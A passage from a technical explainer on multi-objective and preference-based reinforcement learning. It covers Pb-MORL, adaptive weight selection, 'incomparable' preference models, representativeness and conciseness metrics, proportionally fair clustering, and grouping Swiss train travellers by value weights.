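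The third theorem covers non-convex Pareto fronts. If the teacher compares policies on one value at a time, the answers reveal which policies dominate others, and D is kept because no policy dominates it. But the proof requires comparing every pair of policies, and even a task with ten states and four actions has more than a million deterministic policies. Pb-MORL itself trains on weighted sums, so it cannot select D.

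According to the fourth theorem, a reward model that agrees with the teacher on all segments of any length leads to the policy that the teacher considers best. This is reassuring but close to true by definition, and the theorem doesn't show how much worse the policy would be if the reward model were slightly wrong.

### Beating a baseline that knows the true reward

In the experiments, the scripted teacher calculates each segment's discounted reward from the task's true reward function, applies the weights and always prefers the segment with the higher total. The baseline is envelope Q-learning with direct access to the same true reward.

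Mu and colleagues report two measures, expected utility and hypervolume. Expected utility is the average score over uniformly drawn weights, with each weighting using its own policy. For the set A, B and C it is 7.73. Without B it would still be 7.5, so a method that missed the only balanced policy would lose just 3%. Adding D would change nothing. Hypervolume is the size of the region between the front and a reference point that represents a very bad outcome. With (0, 0) as the reference point, A and C alone give an area of 0. Adding B raises it to 42, and adding D raises it to 45, even though no weighting selects D.

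| Task | Objectives | Segment length | Pb-MORL against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine collecting treasure | 2 | 7 | Similar expected utility |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 6 | Similar expected utility, higher hypervolume |
| Gathering gold and gems | 3 | 10 | Expected utility near the optimum, weaker hypervolume |
| Energy storage | 2 | 10 | Higher expected utility, similar hypervolume |
| Driving on a three-lane highway | 3 | 3 and 6 | Higher on both measures |

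Mu and colleagues ran each task with five random seeds and plotted learning curves instead of tabulating final scores. The most surprising result was on the highway task, where the baseline improved, collapsed and slowly recovered over 200,000 training steps, while Pb-MORL improved steadily. The car in this task gets rewards for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane, and a penalty of 1 for a collision.

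The program computes the teacher's answers from the reward that the baseline already has, so extra information cannot explain this result. The true reward also determines the final score, so a perfectly trained baseline could not lose on expected utility. The baseline must therefore have failed to learn the best policies, and the learned reward must have been easier to train on.

Mu and colleagues suggest that the baseline agent concentrated on immediate gains such as speed and had to relearn after collisions, while the agent trained on comparisons learned relative judgements such as "safe overtaking is better than aggressive overtaking". This is possible, but they ran no experiment to isolate the cause. A simpler explanation is that the reward network, which fits totals over whole segments, spreads the collision penalty over the manoeuvres that lead to a crash, so the agent would be penalised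 before it crashes. Training the baseline on a smoothed version of the true reward would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the result doesn't show that comparisons from people, who make mistakes, would beat a well-specified reward.

### The cost of even coverage

A grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 3,003 for the six nutrients of the fruit tree. A single network that takes the weights as input doesn't need separate training at each point, because it can generalise between neighbouring weights. But as the number of objectives grows, the network has to learn more policies and the teacher has to answer under more weightings.

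Drawing weights at random avoids the grid but rarely produces extreme weights. With two objectives, a uniform draw gives safety more than 0.9 of the weight 10% of the time. With five objectives, this happens once in 10,000 draws. The network would then have hardly trained on the weights that suit a resident who cares almost only about safety.

A uniform distribution over weights isn't neutral between policies either, because which policy is optimal for a given weight depends on the units of the rewards. If an engineer measures promptness in tenths of a point, A is worth (100, 0), B (70, 6) and C still (0, 10). C is now optimal for one of the eleven evenly spaced weights, B for one and A for nine. Most of the training therefore goes into A, which ignores safety, even though the people and the policies haven't changed.

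### Choosing weights adaptively

Optimistic linear support chooses each new weighting based on the policies found so far. In the example, it starts by putting all the weight on one value at a time and finds A and C, which score equally at w = 0.5. A weighting where the best known policy changes is called a corner weight. The algorithm trains at this one and finds B, which scores 6.5 there, compared with 5 for A and C. The new corner weights are 4/11 and 2/3. Training at these finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops with the complete set after five rounds, while the grid needs eleven.

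The largest possible shortfall always occurs at a corner weight, so if no policy improves on the known ones at any corner, none improves on them at any weight, and the algorithm can stop. When there are several corner weights, it starts with the one where an optimistic upper bound allows the largest gain. At w = 0.5 in the example, the bound is 10, halfway between the best scores at the two ends. This allows a gain of up to 5, but the actual gain is 1.5.

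*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines this outer loop with deep Q-learning and notes that the bounds are then no longer guaranteed, because nobody knows how close a neural network's policy is to the best one. The outer loop also works with other learning algorithms. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) combines it with a multi-objective version of proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly, to control an electricity network.

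Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, showed that an agent with a complete convex coverage set can act optimally under new weights without further training. In each state, the agent compares the actions that its known policies recommend and takes the one with the highest estimated score under the new weights.

Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, use the same combination of policies to choose where to train next. For each corner weight, they calculate how much the combined policy would improve on the best single one, and pick the weight with the largest improvement. This replaces the optimistic bound with a gain the agent can certainly achieve. They prove that the search ends after finitely many rounds if the learner finds an optimal policy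 each time. If each policy falls short of optimal by at most ε, the final set also falls short by at most ε for every weighting.

They also bound the loss for weights that the agent has not trained on. With two objectives, a grid of weights in steps of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and reward vectors of length at most 1, the bound is 14 points out of a possible 100, even if every trained policy is optimal. The bound is probably pessimistic, but it shows why a coarse grid offers little protection against this loss in long tasks.

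In the submarine task, with 4,000 training steps per round, the new method quickly reached a maximum loss near zero. The 2022 method added policies before they were good enough and then chose the wrong weights to train on. Envelope Q-learning's results varied widely between runs because it drew its weights at random, and they ended up worse than the new method's.

Choosing weights adaptively has drawbacks too. Yang and colleagues did not run optimistic linear support on tasks with more than three objectives, because finding all the corner weights would have taken too much computation. The method would also be awkward to combine with Pb-MORL, because the corner weights would move as the reward model changed during training. If a society contains only a few groups, an algorithm could instead train mostly on those groups' weights, as the 2026 method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues does.

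### Answering under someone else's weights

Pb-MORL requires its teacher to judge by weights other than their own. A hurried resident might have to compare two trips as if promptness counted for 0.37 and safety for 0.63, and then compare the same trips under nine other weightings. Drago and colleagues object that this requires people to put numbers on how well each trip serves each value and then combine them. The teacher also can't interpret the weights without knowing how much safety one point represents. With that knowledge, the teacher would already have most of the reward function the algorithm is supposed to learn.

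A program can do this easily, so the experiments do not test the objection. People could perhaps handle rough versions, such as "suppose safety matters much more to you than speed", but their answers would then determine the exchange rate between the rewards less precisely.

Mu and colleagues present Pb-MORL partly as a way to handle conflicts between raters, such as those who prefer aggressive driving and those who prefer cautious driving. It produces policies for both groups, but it does not collect data on which weights each person holds, so its output doesn't show how many of the town's residents are cautious or which policy to give to whom.

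Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume the opposite, that people answer under their own hidden weights. Their bound on the number of comparisons needed to recover those weights is proportional to the number of objectives and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error quadruples the bound. But they only sketch the proof, which assumes that the differences between the trajectories' reward vectors are known. The result therefore supports learning priorities once the meaning of each value is settled, but gives little support for learning priorities and meanings together from overall choices.

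### Letting people answer "incomparable"

In work from July 2026, Drago and colleagues leave weights out of the question. A person comparing two trajectories can prefer either one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable when each is better on a different value. Most methods discard incomparable cases as failures to decide. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose more consistently when they were allowed to defer a choice, which suggests that forcing an answer adds noise.

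Their model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Let δ be the vector of differences in utility between the trajectories, with one component for each of d objectives. The scores are:

- prefer trajectory 1: half the sum of the components of δ
- prefer trajectory 2: minus half that sum
- equally good: α
- incomparable: κ√d × (standard deviation of the components of δ) + β

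The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. α and β measure how readily a person gives the last two answers, and κ measures sensitivity to conflict. The standard deviation is large when one trajectory is much better on one value and much worse on another.

For the direct street and the original detour, δ is (3, −3). With α = 0.5, β = 0 and κ = 0.5, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 0.70, "equally good" 0.14, and a preference for each route 0.08. The original detour is better than the detour with a missed turn by 1 on both objectives. For this pair, the most likely answer is a preference for the original detour, with a probability of 0.47, and the probability of "incomparable" falls to 0.17.

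Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes training harder. When a person gives this answer, the loss is 0.36 if the model estimates δ as either (3, −3) or (−3, 3), but 1.54 at the midpoint, (0, 0). The loss is therefore not convex. An algorithm that always moves downhill reaches the lowest value of a convex loss, but on a non-convex one it can get stuck at a point that isn't the lowest. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can avoid a non-convex loss if it predicts preference for clear dominance, indifference for equal trajectories and incomparability for strong conflict.

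Drago and colleagues then bound the gap between the predicted and true distributions of answers, assuming that utility is a weighted sum of known features. If training finds the best fit, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. If training stops at another local minimum, the bound has an extra term, proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", which more data does not remove. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they have no efficient equivalent for three.

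Even a perfect fit leaves part of the reward undetermined. The answers determine the sum of the utilities, so the policy that is best under equal weights is always recoverable. With two objectives, the answers also determine the rest of the reward, except for which objective is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many reward vectors produce the same answers. For two objectives, every policy the method finds is Pareto optimal, provided κ is not too low. For three, this holds exactly only when the weights are nearly equal, and approximately for other weights. For more than three, these guarantees are vacuous.

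Setting κ too high makes the method miss policies. If the researchers set it to four times its true value, the model could explain the same answers with only a quarter of the real conflict between objectives. Policy A would appear to be worth (6.25, 3.75) instead of (10, 0), and B (6.625, 6.375) instead of (7, 6). B would seem to dominate A and, for the same reason, C, so a search over all weights would find only B, the compromise, for both hurried and cautious residents.

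Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory in a small grid world and have not tested it on people. Their model describes a single person and best fits someone who has not decided how to weigh the values. A resident with firm priorities may never answer "incomparable", because the direct street is the better trip for anyone in enough of a hurry. Under the model, choosing the street would imply that it has the higher total utility. If the answers of hurried and cautious residents were combined, their opposite preferences would partly cancel in that total, as they do with a single pooled reward.

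## Measuring representativeness and conciseness

After a method has sorted people into groups and given each group its own weights, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use representativeness and conciseness to judge whether the result describes the society well. They calculate both by counting disagreements.

### Counting disagreements

The discordance between a person and a value system is the share of the person's comparisons on which the two disagree. If D_j is the set of overall comparisons that person j made, then the discordance with value system l is

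d_j(l) = (1/|D_j|) Σ δ(p, y),

where p is the probability that the value system gives to the first option. As in the formula for coherence, y is the person's answer, and δ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. For a set of people J,

representativeness = 1 − (1/|J|) Σ_j d_j(group of j).

The discordance between two value systems is the share of pairs that they rank differently, calculated for each person's set of pairs and then averaged over people. Conciseness is the smallest discordance between the value systems of any two groups that have members.

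Suppose five residents of the town each judge the same ten pairs of trips.

| Resident | Group | Disagreements with the group | Discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hurried | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| Ben | Hurried | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| Carla | Hurried | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| David | Cautious | 0 of 10 | 0.0 |
| Eva | Cautious | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |

The average discordance is 0.10, so representativeness is 0.90. If the two groups' value systems rank three of the ten pairs differently, conciseness is 0.30.

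A neural network hardly ever gives two options exactly the same score, so unless the researchers treat small differences as ties, an answer of "equally good" counts as a disagreement with almost any value system. A resident who gives this answer in two of ten comparisons would then have a discordance of at least 0.2, however well the weights suit her.

### Why more groups pull the measures apart

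Giving each person their own value system represents people best, but giving everyone the same one makes the description shortest. Adding a value system can't lower representativeness if people switch to it only when it fits them better. It can't raise conciseness either, because conciseness is a minimum over pairs of groups, and the larger set keeps all the old pairs and adds new ones. In the Swiss train study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues raised the maximum number of groups from 2 to 12, and representativeness rose while conciseness fell.

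Conciseness is a slightly misleading name, since it measures how far apart the groups are, not how many there are. The number of groups does limit how far apart they can be, however. With two values, raising the weight on promptness from 0 to 1 reverses the ranking of any pair of trips at most once. The discordance between two weightings is the share of pairs that reverse between them, so all the weightings lie on a line no longer than 1, with discordance as the distance between them. Three groups can therefore have a conciseness of at most 0.5, and eleven at most 0.1.

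Conciseness is undefined for a single group because there is no other group to compare it with. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues would judge a single-group solution by its representativeness alone, which makes it hard to decide whether to divide the society at all.

### Two ways to combine the measures

Each of the two papers on societies combines the measures into one score, adapted from an index that statisticians use to judge how well an algorithm has clustered data:

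- Dunn-style score (2025) = conciseness / (1 − representativeness), where higher is better
- Ray-Turi-style score (2026) = (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), where lower is better

The original Ray-Turi index has no added 1. Without it, the 2026 score would be the reciprocal of the 2025 score, and the same solution would always be best under both. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues added the 1 because conciseness is likely to reach zero and because they wanted representativeness to count for more. The table shows how the added 1 affects some possible groupings of the five residents.

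| Grouping | Representativeness | Conciseness | Dunn-style | Ray-Turi-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.80 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Two groups | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.077 |
| Three groups, two of them similar | 0.94 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 0.055 |
| One group per resident | 1.00 | 0.10 | infinite | 0 |

Two groups do better than three on the Dunn-style score but worse on the Ray-Turi-style score. Both scores reach their best possible value when each resident has their own group, which summarises nothing, so an algorithm that uses either score needs a limit on the number of groups. How a single group ranks depends on the conciseness the researchers assign to it by convention. If they set it to 1, the Dunn-style score is 5, which is better than the score for two groups, but if they set it to 0, the score is 0, which is worse.

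Conciseness has little effect on the Ray-Turi-style score. In the two-group solution, doubling conciseness from 0.30 to 0.60 would lower the score from 0.077 to 0.063, about as much as raising representativeness from 0.90 to 0.92. In the 2026 tests, average conciseness ranged from 0.03 to 0.16, so the denominator stayed between 1.03 and 1.16 and the score was little more than a rescaled measure of representativeness.

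The Dunn-style score caused a different problem in the train study. It was highest for two groups, but their representativeness was 0.815, hardly better than the 0.807 for a single group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three groups instead, with a representativeness of 0.845 and a conciseness of 0.429. This seems sensible, but it meant overriding their own score. They acknowledge that the score needs more experimental support.

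Many other clustering indices use the distance between every two members of a cluster. These don't suit comparison data, because the discordance between two people is defined only for pairs of options that both judged, and the Swiss travellers had none in common. The Ray-Turi index and the similar Davies-Bouldin index use only the distances from people to their group's centre and between centres. Here the centres are the groups' value systems, which can rank any pair, so researchers can always compare a value system with a person on the pairs that person judged.

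### The questions change the scores

Suppose the researchers ask the five residents about ten more pairs of trips, and in each pair one trip is both faster and safer. All the residents and both value systems prefer that trip. Representativeness rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and conciseness falls from 0.30 to 0.15, although neither the residents nor the groups have changed. The Dunn-style score stays at 3.0 because both of its parts halve. The Ray-Turi-style score improves from 0.077 to 0.043, so researchers could improve it just by asking easy questions.

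A low conciseness score can therefore mean that the groups are alike, or that few of the pairs they compared involved a trade-off on which they differ. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their simulations, where different weights often led to nearly the same preferences over the available trajectories. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both chose their pairs in a similar way.

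### Better fits by luck

Assigning each person to the group that best fits their answers raises representativeness measured on those same answers. Suppose someone answers nine questions, as each Swiss traveller did, by tossing a coin. A random ranking matches half of these answers on average, the best of three independent random rankings matches about 64%, and the best of twelve about 76%. The effect shrinks with more answers. With 100, the best of three matches only about 54%.

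Chance also improves the fit for people with real preferences. If three value systems would each match 80% of a traveller's choices in the long run, and their errors are independent, the best of the three will match about 91% of nine choices on average. This gain is larger than the increase from 0.807 to 0.845 that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found when they went from one group to three. The learned value systems were not independent, so the calculation only shows roughly how large the effect could be. The groups reflected more than chance, since they matched differences in trip purpose, which the algorithm was not given. But without scores on choices kept out of training, the real improvement is unknown.

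The remedy is to choose the groups using some of each person's answers and score them on the rest. In 2026 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues held out half of each simulated agent's 200 comparisons. With nine choices per traveller, researchers could train on eight and test on the ninth, repeating this until every choice had been used for testing. The test answers must not be used to choose the person's group, because that would bring back the inflation.

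### Different weights, same choices

The measures compare value systems by the choices they imply rather than by their weights. This avoids the problem that weights depend on the scale of the rewards. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) similarly proposes combining many value systems into one whose decisions differ as little as possible from those of the individual systems.

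In the earlier example, policies A, B and C are worth (10, 0), (7, 6) and (0, 10) in promptness and safety. With a promptness weight of either 0.7 or 0.9, A ranks first, B second and C last. Two groups with these weights would have a discordance of zero on these policies, and merging them would lose nothing.

Promptness weights of 0.4 and 0.6 lead to opposite preferences between A and C, so the groups count as different under conciseness. But B is the best policy for both, so the car would drive the same way for either group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found cases like this in their simulations and leave open whether to merge such groups. The answer probably depends on the purpose. A taxi company needs only one policy for both groups, while a council that wants to know what its residents care about should keep them separate.

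### What an average hides

If 95 residents each agree with their group on 95% of pairs and five each agree on 40%, representativeness is still 0.92. The average hides the poor fit for those five, as it can with coherence. A value system that reversed every one of their group's choices would fit them better, since it would match 60% of their answers.

An algorithm that maximises representativeness may never help them. Suppose it can add one more group. It could split the 95 residents so that their agreement rises to 98%, or give the five a value system that matches 95% of their choices. Abia and colleagues describe a family of standards that treat such cases differently. If d_j is person j's distance from the chosen value system, each standard minimises

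(Σ_j d_j^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the formula gives the total distance, so it favours the same solution as representativeness. Larger values of p give more weight to people with larger distances, and at p = ∞ only the largest distance counts. Abia and colleagues use the formula to find a single consensus for everyone, but it also works if d_j is each person's discordance with their own group.

| Use of the extra group | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
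|---|---|---|---|
| Split the 95 | 4.90 | 1.36 | 0.60 |
| Help the five | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Splitting the majority is slightly better by representativeness, but helping the five is clearly better by the other two standards. Abia and colleagues recommend p = 1 when people's values are fairly similar, and p = ∞ when minority interests need protection. For example, when a city lets residents vote on part of its budget, few vote for wheelchair ramps, but the ramps matter greatly to those who need them. Abia and colleagues warn that p = ∞ can produce a result far from what the majority wants, and that a suitable value between 1 and ∞ is hard to find.

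Judging a solution by its worst-represented person also requires many answers from each person. If all 388 Swiss travellers had the same 85% chance of agreeing with their group on each choice, there would still be an 89% chance that at least one agreed on four or fewer of nine choices. The lowest individual score would then be due to chance rather than a poor grouping.

The score of the worst-represented group is a steadier measure. In the train study, the three groups scored 0.865, 0.816 and 0.797, so the lowest was about 0.05 below the overall score of 0.845. But this measure can miss poorly represented people if most of their group is well represented. If the five residents belong to the same group as the 95, its score is still 0.92. Reporting the distribution of individual scores on held-out answers would show more than any single number.

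### When a bloc deserves its own group

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) protects large blocs of people instead of the worst-off individual. An algorithm places k centres to serve n people, and each person uses the nearest one. Any n/k people are entitled to their own centre if some available location is closer to each of them than the centre they use now. Such a bloc is called a blocking coalition, and a solution is proportional if it has none. Here the centres would be the groups' value systems and the distance would be discordance. With three groups, a third of the residents could object to a solution. The five poorly represented residents out of 100 could object only if there were at least 20 groups.

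Maximising representativeness for a fixed number of groups is the same as minimising the total distance from people to their centres, which statisticians call the k-median problem. Chen and colleagues show how this can treat a bloc unfairly. Suppose a city builds three parks for a sprawling suburb and two dense districts that are close together but far from the suburb, each area with a third of the population. Minimising the total distance puts two parks in the suburb and makes the districts share one. A proportional solution gives each area a park. It doesn't require the city to decide in advance which groups to protect, which helps if one of the districts is home to an ethnic minority that the data do not identify.

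The argument is less convincing for value systems. Imagine 90 residents on the line of weightings described earlier, where the distance between two residents is the share of pairs on which they disagree. Fifteen are at 0, fifteen at 0.4, thirty at 0.9 and thirty at 1. The table compares two ways of placing three value systems.

| Value systems at | Representativeness | Lowest individual score | Conciseness |
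|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.967 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.2, 0.9 and 1 | 0.933 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Only the second solution is proportional, because in the first the thirty residents at 1 could all do better with a value system of their own. But the second is worse on every measure in the table. It removes a 10% mismatch for thirty people and creates a 20% mismatch for thirty others. Chen and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which a bloc can object only if all its members would be more than ρ times closer to the new centre. This doesn't help here, because the distance for the residents at 1 would fall to zero. Requiring a minimum reduction in discordance, such as 0.15, would work better.

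*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) argues that Chen's standard is too weak. In its example, a large cluster deserves ten of the eleven centres and a small cluster deserves one. Chen's standard also allows one centre for the large cluster and ten for the small one, since everyone in the large cluster already has a centre at their own location. This objection matters less for value systems, because any number of people can use the same one and extra copies would be useless.

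### What a proportional method can guarantee

A proportional solution does not always exist. Chen and colleagues give an example in which three centres must be placed for two distant groups of three people, so at least one group gets no more than one centre. In that group, each person's distances to three possible locations are 1, 2 and 4, in a different order for each person. Wherever the centre goes, some other location is twice as close for two of the three people.

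Their algorithm, Greedy Capture, comes close. It draws a circle around every possible centre and expands all the circles at the same rate. When a circle contains n/k people who have no centre yet, the algorithm opens that centre and assigns those people to it. The circles around open centres keep expanding and take in any unassigned people they reach. When the algorithm finishes, no group of n/k people would all be more than 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times closer to some other possible centre.

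*Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee a factor below 2.1508 in general. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (2026), by the same authors, proves that a factor of 2 is always possible if every person's own position can serve as a centre, with a proof generated by ChatGPT-5.6-Sol. This result holds even for any bloc larger than n/(k + 1), which with three groups means more than a quarter of the people instead of a third. The factor of 2 would apply to residents whose choices exactly follow some set of weights, because those weights could serve as a group's value system. For other residents, only the general limits would apply, because no group could take their positions.

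All these guarantees assume the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Discordance satisfies it when everyone judges the same pairs, but can violate it when they don't. Suppose Ana judged only pairs on which the hurried and cautious value systems agree, and she agrees with both every time. Her distance to each is zero, although the distance between them is 0.30.

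*A few good choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) gives a guarantee that needs no distances between people or options. Each person only has to rank the candidates, and here people could rank value systems by how well they fit their answers. The paper proves that five candidates can always be chosen so that no majority prefers an outside candidate to all five. In some cases at least three are necessary. For a set of ten, the paper's formula lowers the share of people who could prefer an outsider to the whole set from a half to about 30%. This is much weaker than Chen's standard, under which 10% of people could object to a set of ten.

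Researchers can check a particular solution for blocking coalitions even where no guarantee applies. For each candidate weighting, they would count the people whose answers it fits better than their group's value system does, and see whether the count reaches n/k. Chen and colleagues prove that a random sample of people is enough for an approximate check, and that the sample size needed does not grow with the population. The check should use held-out answers because, with only nine choices per person, many people's answers will fit some other weighting better by chance.

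## Grouping people who share a value system

Representativeness and conciseness measure how good a grouping is, but researchers still need a way to find one. They could fit a group's weights to its members' choices if they knew who the members were, and they could match each person to the best-fitting group if they knew each group's weights. Because they know neither at the start, social value system learning (SVSL), the method in the 2025 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, begins with a random guess and alternates between improving the group assignments and improving the weights.

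### Assign, refit, repeat

The researchers set a maximum number of groups. SVSL gives each group random weights, gives all the groups one shared reward network, and then repeats two steps:

1. Each person joins the group whose weights best fit that person's overall choices.
2. A few training steps adjust each group's weights to its members' choices. The same steps adjust the shared rewards, with the penalty described earlier for contradicting people's judgements about single values.

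This is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is each person's group.

Even a poor initial guess can be enough. Suppose the rewards for promptness and safety are already right, and two groups start with promptness weights of 0.55 and 0.45. With these weights, the probability of choosing the direct street over the detour is 57% for the first group and 43% for the second. Residents who usually take the street therefore join the first group. Most of them are hurried residents, who take it about 77% of the time, so refitting raises the group's promptness weight to about 0.7. The second group's weight falls to about 0.3 in the same way.

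### One policy for the worst-off group

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues took this cycle from MaxMin-RLHF, where Chakraborty and colleagues use it to group people who compare a language model's responses. Each group has its own reward model. A person joins the group whose model gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together, and each model then trains on its members' choices. In one test, GPT-4 simulated 60 users, each with one of two sets of preferences. The researchers set the number of groups to two in advance, and after four rounds every user was in the right group.

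When two groups have separate reward models, the models can differ in many ways, which makes it hard to say what the groups disagree about. SVSL's groups share a reward vector and differ only in a few weights.

The two methods also use the groups differently. MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy for everybody. At each step it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for straying far from the original model. The table applies this rule to the three policies from the earlier example, which score (10, 0), (7, 6) and (0, 10) on promptness and safety.

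| Policy | Score for hurried residents | Score for cautious residents | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| C | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The rule picks B, which suits a bus that carries both kinds of resident. SVSL keeps the two weightings separate, so a taxi could follow A for one passenger and C for the next.

Choosing the worst-off group requires comparing one group's reward with another's, and people's choices don't determine how to make that comparison. If we subtract 5 points from every score for the hurried residents, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choices, but the hurried residents become the worst off under all three policies and the rule picks A. SVSL avoids this problem because it never compares scores between groups.

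Chakraborty and colleagues tested the rule on a seven-billion-parameter language model, again with GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 used the minority's preferences to compare the new model's answers with the original's. It preferred the new answers only 45% to 46% of the time when the model used a single reward trained on ten majority users for every minority user. With MaxMin-RLHF, it preferred them 56% to 60% of the time across three datasets. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its groups from equal numbers of users, so the fairer comparison is a single reward also trained on equal numbers, which scored 52% to 54%. Each test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven points.

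### Pushing the groups apart

On its own, SVSL's refit could produce two groups with almost the same weights. To discourage this, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues subtract a separation term from the loss on people's overall choices. They can't use conciseness itself for this term because it counts disagreements, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't reverse the ranking of any pair. The count then stays the same, so training gets no signal about which way to move the weights.

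They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, which changes smoothly. If two groups pick the first option with probabilities p and q, and m is the average of p and q, the divergence is

H(m) − ½(H(p) + H(q)), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H measures uncertainty and is largest at a probability of 0.5. The divergence is 0 when p and q are equal and at most log 2 (about 0.69). SVSL averages the divergence over each person's pairs and then over people, and subtracts the average for the two most similar groups.

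| Probabilities of picking the first option | Disagreement counted by conciseness | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 and 0.23 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.17 |

The divergence is close to zero for the near-tie in the second row, as it should be. In the third row, both groups prefer the first option, one much more firmly than the other, yet their divergence is larger than that between the hurried and cautious residents in the first row. SVSL can therefore reduce its loss by making one group more decisive than another, which does not improve conciseness.

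The separation term also doesn't limit the number of groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hoped that SVSL would leave some groups empty when fewer were needed, but in the train study the number of groups always equalled the maximum allowed, which ranged from two to twelve. They attribute this to the assignment step, in which people join whichever group fits them best, regardless of conciseness. A group empties only if it is the best fit for nobody, which is unlikely with 388 people, so in practice the researchers choose the number of groups.

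### Escaping a poor grouping

The cycle can also get stuck on a poor grouping. For example, a town might have hurried, balanced and cautious residents, and a limit of three groups. If two groups start among the hurried residents, the third may take in everybody else. Nobody then moves, because each person is already in the best-fitting group of the three, even though merging the two hurried groups and splitting the third would be better.

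SVSL therefore keeps a pool of candidate solutions, each with its own groups, weights and reward network. For three groups, the pool held five candidates and the search ran for 200 rounds. In each round, the algorithm:

1. picks a candidate, favouring those with better scores
2. mutates it in some rounds, with an initial probability of 20%
3. runs three cycles of assigning and refitting
4. puts the result into the pool.

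A mutation either removes a group and distributes its members among the others, or adds a group and moves each person into it with 10% probability. It also adds random noise to the weights and the reward network, with more noise for candidates that score badly. In the stuck town, removing one of the hurried groups and later adding a new one could free the balanced residents.

A new candidate replaces an old one that it dominates on coherence, representativeness, conciseness and number of groups. When the pool overflows, the algorithm removes the candidates with the most groups first, but it always keeps the ones with the best coherence and the best Dunn-style score.

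The search is not guaranteed to find the best grouping. In the train study, ten runs from different random starts gave similar results. The standard deviation was 0.007 for representativeness and at most 14 people for the size of any group. This suggests the search is fairly stable, at least with three groups.

### Three groups of train travellers

The 388 Swiss travellers chose between train routes that differed in travel time, fare, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). They were answering a survey about hypothetical routes, according to Apollo, a choice-modelling software package that includes the data, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the data as real-world.

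The table shows the averages over ten runs with three groups. SVSL did not use the last four columns.

| Group | People | Weights on time, cost, comfort | Representativeness | Income (francs) | Has a car | Business trip | Shopping trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 0.865 | 75,090 | 37% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 0.797 | 84,128 | 43% | 23% | 3% |
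| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 0.816 | 69,294 | 31% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | – | 0.845 | 76,508 | 38% | 9% | 8% |

The three value systems are clearly different. Their conciseness is 0.429, and it cannot exceed 0.667 for three value systems because at least two of them must agree about each pair of routes.

The gain in representativeness is smaller. A single group scored 0.807, so the three groups fit about one more choice for every three travellers. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, since the single group had 5,000 training steps and each candidate in the larger searches had only about 1,000. But some of it may come from chance, because the paper describes no held-out choices. SVSL generalised poorly when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on held-out comparisons in simulated tasks in 2026.

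Coherence was again perfect, but that only shows that the networks learned the researchers' own labelling rules.

### Who is in the groups

Trip purpose provides the best evidence that the groups are meaningful. The share of business travellers in the time group is 143% higher than in the whole sample, and the share of shoppers in the cost group is 92% higher. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people typically prioritise time on business trips and prefer cheaper options when shopping.

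These percentages represent small numbers of people. The sample has about 37 business travellers, and about 20 of them are in the time group. A random group the size of the time group would contain about eight, and fewer than one in 10,000 such groups would contain 20 or more, so this pattern is very unlikely to be luck. The cost group contains about six of the 32 shoppers, compared with three expected by chance. A random group of 38 travellers would include six or more shoppers about 8% of the time, and the researchers looked at six characteristics in each of three groups, so this pattern could be chance. It appeared consistently across their ten runs, but those runs all used the same 388 people, so the consistency doesn't make chance less likely. Nearly three quarters of the shoppers are in the comfort group.

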